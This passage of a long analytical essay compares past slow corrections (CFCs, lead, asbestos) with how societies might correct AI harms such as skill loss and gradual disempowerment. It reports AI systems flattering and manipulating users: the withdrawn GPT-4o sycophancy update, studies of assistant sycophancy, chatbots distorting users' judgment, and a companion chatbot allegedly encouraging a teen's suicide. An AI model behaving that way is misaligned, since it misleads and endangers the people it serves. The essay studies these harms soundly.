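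Both groups can be right about the same farm. Suppose its normal yield rises from 100 to 300 units while the share it loses to one degree of warming doubles from 5 to 10 percent. The loss from a degree of warming grows sixfold, from 5 units to 30, but the farmer is still much better off, harvesting 270 units in a warm year instead of 95.

So the farmer has not adapted in the sense that matters to this dispute. This makes little difference for grain, because extra grain replaces lost grain, but it matters more when growth produces something different from what people lost. An insurer whose profits triple could afford to retrain staff who have lost the ability to judge claims, but the profits alone do not restore that ability. Burgess and colleagues also argue that richer societies protect themselves better. Their example is closer to real adaptation, since improved levees and warnings in Louisiana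 after Hurricane Katrina reduced the damage from Hurricane Ida in 2021.

### How long the famous corrections took

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They tightened it several times, and rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs by 1996.

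Recovery is much slower than regulation because the gases stay in the air for decades. In 2016 the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues reported that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. The 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066, 92 years after the warning.

Leaded petrol lasted longer. Several American workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, but sales resumed after an official inquiry. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies far above its natural level. The US government ordered the first cuts in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme has estimated that ending its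 use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year, though any such figure depends on uncertain estimates of the effects of low doses of lead.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Britain regulated the dust in some factories in 1931. In 1960, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is otherwise very rare. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

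| Harm | Early warning | Stronger evidence | First rule | Effective end | Years from evidence to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1985 | 1978 (US) | 1996 (rich countries) | 11 to 22 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1924 | 1965 | 1973 | 1996 | 31 to 72 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1960 | 1931 | 1999 | 39 to 101 |

The last column gives a range because people can reasonably disagree about when the evidence became good. The deaths of 1924 showed that the additive could poison the workers who handled it, but not that exhaust fumes harmed children. Counting from the first warning makes societies look slower than counting from the proof, so people can choose the starting point that suits their argument. But even the shorter lags for lead and asbestos are more than 30 years.

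Counting the years until use ended is also a strict measure, because a partial response can do a great deal of good. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between surveys in the late 1970s and around 1990, years before the final ban. Delay was deadlier with asbestos. A Dutch study estimated that banning it in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have resulted in about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands than the actual ban in 1993, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay.

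### Alarms that proved false

Some past warnings were wrong, and acting on a wrong warning has downsides too. A history of late responses therefore doesn't show that people should have heeded every warning. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count the false alarms. They found 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that the risk did not exist.

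Only four cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner give the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
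| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms concerned slow harms. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. American regulators also held back approval of irradiated food for years. The other two concerned sudden threats, a crop disease and the swine flu of 1976. The government vaccinated 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December 1976, officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease linked to the vaccine, six of them fatal.

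The 28 real risks on the critics' lists of supposed overreactions included asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer. Aaron Wildavsky, who advocated resilience, had included acid rain and global warming among his examples of overreaction.

Four in 88 is still a poor estimate of how often precaution goes wrong. The 88 cases came from critics' complaints, so the figure measures how often those complaints met Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm. A study of the error rate would have to start from a list of precautionary rules. The definition is also hard to satisfy, since scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the count would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent.

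Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or disputed statistical associations as proven causes. A study using such criteria could classify nonexistent risks as real, and would then find few false alarms however many there were. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but maintain that genuine false alarms are rare.

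The 11 unregulated cases may matter most to a dispute about public concern, because the public can be quicker to overreact than regulators are. Many British parents were frightened enough to refuse the MMR vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner do not count this scare as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

#### Recurring panics about new technology

The public has been quick to worry about new media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency and helped bring about laws to restrict them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed television and then video games for it.

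Orben, a psychologist, describes a four-stage cycle. People become worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they repeat the questions their predecessors asked about the previous technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

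This history is a problem for the bias view, because addiction, weakened character and lost attention are all gradual harms, and people became alarmed about them within a few years of the technology's arrival. Supporters of the adaptation view can add that radio did not ruin a generation. However, Orben does not argue that the fears were baseless. In these cases, society moved on without evidence settling the concern. Parents may have stopped worrying about radio because it was harmless, because families learned to manage it, or because they got used to it.

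*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, offers one reason why such fears fade. People with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. The researchers warn that this does not make any particular fear false. But the finding suggests that novelty causes much of the alarm. That is compatible with the bias view, since people may worry when a new device arrives and then stop watching during the decades in which a slow harm would build up.

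### Which cases people remember

Every list of past cases is a selection, and the selection can determine the conclusion. Suppose a country faces 100 slow harms in a century. Engineers and inspectors fix 50 within a few years, 30 take decades to fix, and nobody ever notices the other 20. An author who collects scandals will find the 30 and conclude that correction always comes late. One who collects solved problems could find all 80 and, because the unnoticed 20 are on no record, conclude that harms are always corrected.

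Quick corrections are easy to forget because little happened. Few people remember how efficiently regulators dealt with nitrites in bacon. Nitrites prevent botulism, but scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds within a year after monitoring began.

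The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which contains Hansen and Tickner's chapter, has the opposite slant. Its editors wanted to learn from failures, and every case study in the first volume (2001) was of a warning that authorities had missed. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Across both volumes, the agency describes precautionary action in only five of 34 case studies. These collections are good evidence of how correction fails, but not of how often it fails.

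Burke and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because they tested a broad set of outcomes and reported the failures along with the successes. But they could include only outcomes that people had measured for at least 20 years and that researchers already knew to be sensitive to the weather. Societies probably correct unmeasured harms less often, so the figure of six in 21 may overstate how often they correct harms overall. The figure also counts declines in sensitivity over a few decades, so it isn't the probability that a society will eventually correct a given harm.

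### What separates fast correction from slow

People who study these cases often point to five conditions that favour a quick response: a clear measure of the harm, a firmly established cause, a cheap substitute for its source, a weak lobby and damage that can be reversed. The cases support some of these conditions much better than others. There are also too few cases to separate the conditions properly, since the lobby is often weaker where a cheap substitute exists.

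Of the possible reasons societies correct some slow harms, the availability of a *cheap substitute* has the best support. Air conditioning was already on sale, vitamin C was easy to add to bacon, and chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs. American refiners had to supply unleaded petrol in the 1970s partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet pollution rules. Progress is harder when there is no remedy to buy. Burke and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated a way to limit the effect of heat on conflict, and African civil conflict is one of the outcomes that became more sensitive to heat.

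A clear measure of a harm seems to help societies correct it, but isn't strictly necessary. Routine readings at a British research station revealed the ozone hole, and tests of bacon let inspectors check whether producers had complied. But heat deaths fell even though most households didn't know the figures. Burke and colleagues list missing information as one explanation for weak adaptation, because people may not realize that they are exposed or that the exposure is hurting them. A measure is probably most important when the people affected don't feel the harm.

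*Attribution*, tracing a harm to its cause firmly enough for someone to change course or answer for it, is clearly not sufficient for correcting the harm. Mesothelioma is tied to a single cause, asbestos, about as closely as any disease is, yet Britain took 39 years after that evidence appeared to ban asbestos completely. Attribution isn't always necessary either. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, they had a well-supported theory that CFCs destroyed ozone, but scientists had not yet firmly established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

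Industry lobbying remains one likely reason for the long delays. The makers of asbestos and the lead additive had large businesses to protect, and for decades they funded research and disputed the evidence against their products. Hansen and Tickner describe manufacturing doubt as a deliberate strategy of some industry groups. CFC producers were also powerful and at first resisted regulation, but the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. A powerful industry may therefore delay correction mainly when it has no replacement product to sell.

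*Reversibility* affects how much a response achieves more than it affects how soon the response comes. Blood lead fell quickly once petrol contained less of it, but adults whose brains had developed under heavy exposure did not regain the lost ability. Britain still had more than 2,000 mesothelioma deaths a year two decades after it banned asbestos, because the disease takes so long to appear. Irreversible harm does not seem to prompt faster action, since asbestos was among the slowest harms to be corrected.

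The speed of correction may depend more on how easily people can give up the technology. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, "it is no longer easily controlled", because the rest of society has adjusted to it. Early on, the technology is easier to control, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Spray cans were easy to change in 1978, but asbestos was in the walls of schools, hospitals and ships, and a ban on new sales did not remove it.

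The cases also suggest a sixth condition, a sudden event, which fits the adaptation view less well. Several slow problems received a strong response only after such an event. France greatly reduced its heat deaths after the 2003 heatwave killed thousands of people, though Burke and colleagues found that this only brought its sensitivity to heat down to the level of the rest of Europe. Louisiana rebuilt its flood defences after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and 13 years after a warning that described the danger but had no picture to show it.

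## Whether AI leaves people the time and the means to correct it

Rich countries took 11 years to stop producing CFCs after scientists reported the ozone hole, and that was the fastest of the three corrections. AI could be harder to correct because it may change too quickly for a response that takes a decade or more, and because it may weaken the workers, voters and institutions that forced the earlier responses. People who hold the adaptation view need to address both possibilities, because their view relies heavily on how earlier harms turned out.

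### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. A system with a *time horizon* of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

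The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doublings also don't all add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above half an hour. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, but the recent growth beyond one hour was not.

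It is much less clear how far these results apply to ordinary work, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

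OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates, based on METR's tests, of the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

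Real projects have unclear goals and depend on other people's work, so some gap is unsurprising. But a system that can finish nearly half of its makers' half-day research jobs alone can probably do much of a claims handler's work.

### How fast people are adopting it

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than its abilities are growing. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods and services, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use,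 every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a much higher recent average, 40.7 percent, for firms with at least 250 employees.

Other measures of AI adoption are higher than the Census figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in the records of Ramp, a payments company, bought an AI product or service in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a similar figure for "all businesses", apparently from the same records. However, Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. Individuals have also adopted AI faster than the Census figures suggest. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled in three years, to 44 percent.

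The share of firms using AI grew by about two-fifths between the Census surveys of November 2025 and October 2026. Over the same ten and a half months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow nearly eightfold. The comparison is rough, because a share that starts at 17 percent cannot grow eightfold. Still, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organizations change more slowly than the technology.

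Many firms that use AI use it lightly. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted a 1.4 percent gain in productivity and a 0.7 percent cut in jobs over the next three years. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 percent of firms in the Census survey reported no effect on their total employment.

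These answers are reassuring about jobs up to early 2026, when both surveys ended. They are weaker evidence about the effects of models released since. They are almost no evidence about skills, because an executive could truthfully report no change in staff numbers or output while the firm's claims handlers were getting worse at judging claims.

### Which speed matters

The pace of adoption limits how quickly most gradual harms develop. A claims handler cannot lose a skill by relying on a system the insurer has not bought, however capable it is. If adoption were the only limit, the 2026 figures would suggest that societies have years to respond to many of these harms.

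But counting the firms that use AI doesn't show how many decisions each one leaves to it. Suppose that, among many insurers of similar size, the share using AI rises from 20 to 30 percent, while the share of decisions each of them leaves to AI rises from 10 to 40 percent. Adoption grows by half, but the share of all decisions made by AI rises from 2 to 12 percent. Once a firm has installed a system, the supplier can improve it overnight without anyone at the firm having to decide again whether to adopt it.

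Harm can also start before AI is adopted. An insurer that expects AI to judge claims in five years has a reason to stop training claims handlers now. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. Firms and workers stop building skills that they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skills makes the replacement more likely. The pace of this harm depends on what people believe about future AI, so surveys of AI adoption would not detect it.

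AI may also speed up its own development. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Narayanan has said that the "normal technology" framework holds only until AI can improve itself without human help, so the redacted evidence bears directly on whether the framework still applies.

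#### Whether these harms are gradual at all

Some AI harms may be both gradual and fast, since small steps can add up over three years as well as over thirty. Speed makes such a harm easier to notice but harder to stop in time.

The earlier model of a moving baseline shows why. People in that model become alarmed when a harm is 10 units above its level of five years before. A harm that starts at zero and grows by *g* units a year gets there after 10/*g* years, as long as that takes no more than five years. If the response needs another *R* years to stop the growth, the harm has by then reached

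*g* × (10/*g* + *R*) = 10 + *gR*.

| Growth per year | Years until alarm | Harm if the response takes 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 3.3 | 43 |
| 10 | 1 | 120 |

The fastest harm causes alarm after a year but ends up almost three times as large as the middle one. To hold it to 43 units, the response would have to take 3.3 years instead of 11. People may respond that quickly, because an obvious, fast-growing problem gets more attention than a creeping one. The model unrealistically assumes that the response takes equally long in both cases. But if AI harms grow quickly, slow institutions will be a bigger problem than a public that fails to notice.

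### Disruptions that weaken the response to one another

Having time to correct AI helps only if people can still act. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could gradually take that ability away even if no single system is very powerful. Kasirzadeh contrasts this *accumulative* risk with the more familiar *decisive* kind, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

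The process has four steps. It begins with a *perturbation*, a local disturbance such as a fault in one AI model. The disturbance then *spreads* through connections to other systems, as one mistaken trade can set off automated trading elsewhere. Next, the effects *compound* as one system's error becomes another's input, or as the damage feeds back and worsens the original problem. Finally, society crosses a *threshold* beyond which a small shock causes a large and abrupt change.

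Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

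A simplified calculation shows why gradual damage matters. Suppose that a long blackout ends in disaster only if the emergency services, the payment system and public cooperation all fail. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If years of slow damage raise each chance to 50 percent, the chance of disaster becomes 1 in 8. This tenfold increase in each safeguard's chance of failing makes disaster a thousand times as likely. Anyone who assessed the three safeguards separately would badly underestimate the danger, even with perfect information about each.

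The same calculation supports the case for resilience. Restoring one of the three safeguards to its original condition would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 8 to 1 in 80. People can therefore make a collapse much less likely without preventing every disruption, or even understanding how the disruptions all interact.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that failures spread, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. A second objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to monitor the warning signs. However,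 nobody has yet established where the thresholds lie or which signs would come first, and the paper leaves both for later work.

The scenario is therefore a coherent account of how a collapse could happen, but it includes no estimate of how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly criticize it for relying too much on attackers, since the final collapse needs a cyberattack to set it off.

### When institutions need people less

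Kulveit and colleagues hypothesize a *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. People could lose control this way without an attack or a final collapse. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why these institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly.

People control institutions partly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people to function. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to keep them fairly healthy, educated and willing. Firms need workers, and those workers spend their wages at other firms, which try to give them what they want. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent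 of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this dependence protects them because they have never lived without it.

If AI does the work, institutions can manage with less human cooperation. Today, the insurer's claims handlers can stop all claims by going on strike. Once AI makes most of the decisions, a strike might only delay claims briefly. A state that taxes AI companies' profits instead of wages would also lose less if its citizens were poor or discontented. People would keep the formal right to strike or vote, but they would have less bargaining power.

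The governments that restricted lead and asbestos depended on the labour and taxes of the people those substances harmed. If that was one reason they eventually acted, the record of past corrections offers less reassurance about AI, which could end that dependence.

#### Why people might not stop it

Kulveit and colleagues offer several reasons why people might not simply refuse to hand over control. A firm that insists on human judgment may lose business to a cheaper and faster rival, so even managers who dislike the result are under pressure to use AI. An expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of more computing power. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules apply to human workers but have few equivalents for AI, which makes replacing people cheaper still.

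Control of one institution also affects the others. Voters could use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their new wealth on lobbying and persuasion. Each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

The early stages could be comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer through investments or state payments while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more extreme *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Rising incomes would make the first stage hard to notice, since people would feel no loss in daily life that might prompt them to act before the second.

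#### How strong the dependence is

Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. They supply little labour, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote, so formal rights can evidently protect people whose work isn't needed. Supporters of the hypothesis could answer that pensioners' societies still depend on the work of their children and grandchildren, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would last if institutions no longer depended on human work.

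States that live on oil revenue may be the closest thing to a test of this hypothesis. They depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, so they should be less accountable. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it discovered oil. These mixed results suggest that when a state stops needing its citizens' labour, the danger is mainly where other protections are weak. But even an oil state needs soldiers and officials, whom AI might also replace, so the comparison could understate the danger.

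#### The objection that people will fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for portraying the public as passive. The feedback loops they describe almost always make the harm worse, but harm also provokes resistance, and people respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has already done. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Film and television writers have already gone on strike partly over AI.

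Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so the three may adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. One region could then learn from another's mistakes. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition suggests that a region that limits AI may fall behind and come under pressure to drop its limits.

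The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They argue that it will weaken as people lose economic power, and Jedlička does not show that it won't. The Luddites are not an encouraging precedent either. They failed even though Britain still needed their labour, after it sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

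Jedlička's point is more convincing as a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. If people resist, there will be reversals and open conflicts, and some countries may change course. This only partly supports the adaptation view, because a violent struggle over AI could do a lot of damage even if it eventually produced better rules. Resistance also requires people to become alarmed, so a warning about disempowerment may prove false because people acted on it.

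Kulveit and colleagues think that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not. That matters less here than their disagreement about whether competition will push people out of decisions they could keep and would prefer to keep. Even if everyone survived in comfort, a lasting loss of political influence would justify far more concern than the public now shows.

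### Skills after using AI

Both hypotheses are about whole societies, and nobody has tested them directly. Researchers have tested whether using AI makes people less able to work without it, which is one small part of the question. If it does, an insurer that wants to return decisions to its staff may find that the staff can no longer make them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans, which Grace Liu and her colleagues ran later than her experiments on the frozen lake. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One of the two groups had an AI assistant that already had the solutions and would provide them on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem,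 and their pay did not depend on their answers.

The people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group. They also skipped more problems. But the way the researchers excluded people probably inflated the gap. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. More weak participants stayed in the AI group because they could pass by copying the AI's answers.

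The second experiment fixed this by measuring ability with a short test before anyone had help, rather than with problems that one group solved using AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared, in case the sudden change on screen had disturbed the AI group. The third experiment used a similar design for reading comprehension.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
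|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions experiment was better controlled, so its estimate of a 6 percentage point fall is more believable than the estimate of 17. The rise in skipping there was not statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people solve fewer problems afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them give up, although the reading experiment found both effects.

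How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who reported using it mainly to get answers later solved only 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89 percent, and ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions. They were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, although the first test had not shown a significant difference.

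#### Lost skill or missed practice

Liu and colleagues did not test whether these effects build up over months. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems followed immediately, so the effect could have worn off by the next day. The control group had also just practised on a dozen problems without help, while many people in the AI group had not. Part of the gap may therefore reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The distinction hardly matters for a trainee who has never learned to judge a claim, but an experienced handler might recover after a few days of practice.

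The researchers suggest that the effect could grow. When AI finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect every task to be that quick, so working without AI feels harder than it used to. They would then hand over more work, which would shift their expectations further and give them a reason to avoid the practice that could restore the skill. The idea is plausible, but the experiments did not track anyone long enough to test it.

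Longer studies also point to some loss of learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but on a later exam without it, those who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. André Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework.

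Evidence from experienced professionals is closer to the handler's situation. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced an AI system that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one in 28 percent of the examinations they did without AI. In the months afterwards, that rate fell to 22 percent for examinations they still did without it. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, skilled people can lose some of their ability within months, much sooner than the three years in the hypothetical insurance case. The centres could at least detect the decline, because they recorded how often doctors found growths.

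#### Disempowerment in everyday chatbot use

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied judgment in ordinary life instead of performance on tests. They searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for cases in which the exchange could distort a user's picture of reality or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Some users, for example, appeared to send messages written by the chatbot, unchanged, to people close to them.

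Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in discussions of relationships and other personal matters and became more frequent over time. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 10,000 severe cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The study used conversation text to measure the *potential* for disempowerment, so it cannot show how many users actually lost control of a decision.

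Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. This weakens the case for expecting companies to correct such harms in response to complaints, because the users most at risk may be among the most satisfied.

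## How AI harms have been met so far

Users' approval can hide a harm from the company that ought to correct it, and in April 2025 it helped cause one. OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within five days. Few other AI harms have had such a quick response. Companies and governments took months or years to act on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and in most cases nobody has shown that the harm has shrunk.

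### A model withdrawn in five days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

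The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it early liked it. The company had no pre-release test for flattery.

Trial and error worked here as Lindblom and Wildavsky described it. The mistake became apparent within days, its cause was clear, and the old version was still available. OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release. That August it reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to less than 6 percent of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 percent with an earlier model.

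But the change was also sudden. Users could compare the updated model with the one they had used a week before. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the updated model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. If OpenAI had reached the same point through a year of small updates, perhaps none of them would have caused an outcry.

A more gradual form of the problem already existed. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and other researchers showed that five leading AI assistants tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and that people's ratings encouraged it. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally, but it committed to testing for it only after the public failure, 18 months after the study. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did.

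The rollback reversed a sudden increase in ChatGPT's flattery, but the earlier level may not have been safe either. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so withdrawing it did not address any part the chatbot may have played in his death. Fortune (2026) reports that his family claims ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and that OpenAI denies responsibility.

### Companion chatbots and minors

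Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. One of the best known, Character.AI, lets people talk to millions of characters made by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to kill himself, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

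The main response came a year later, when Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The limit took effect in late November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. The parties settled the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

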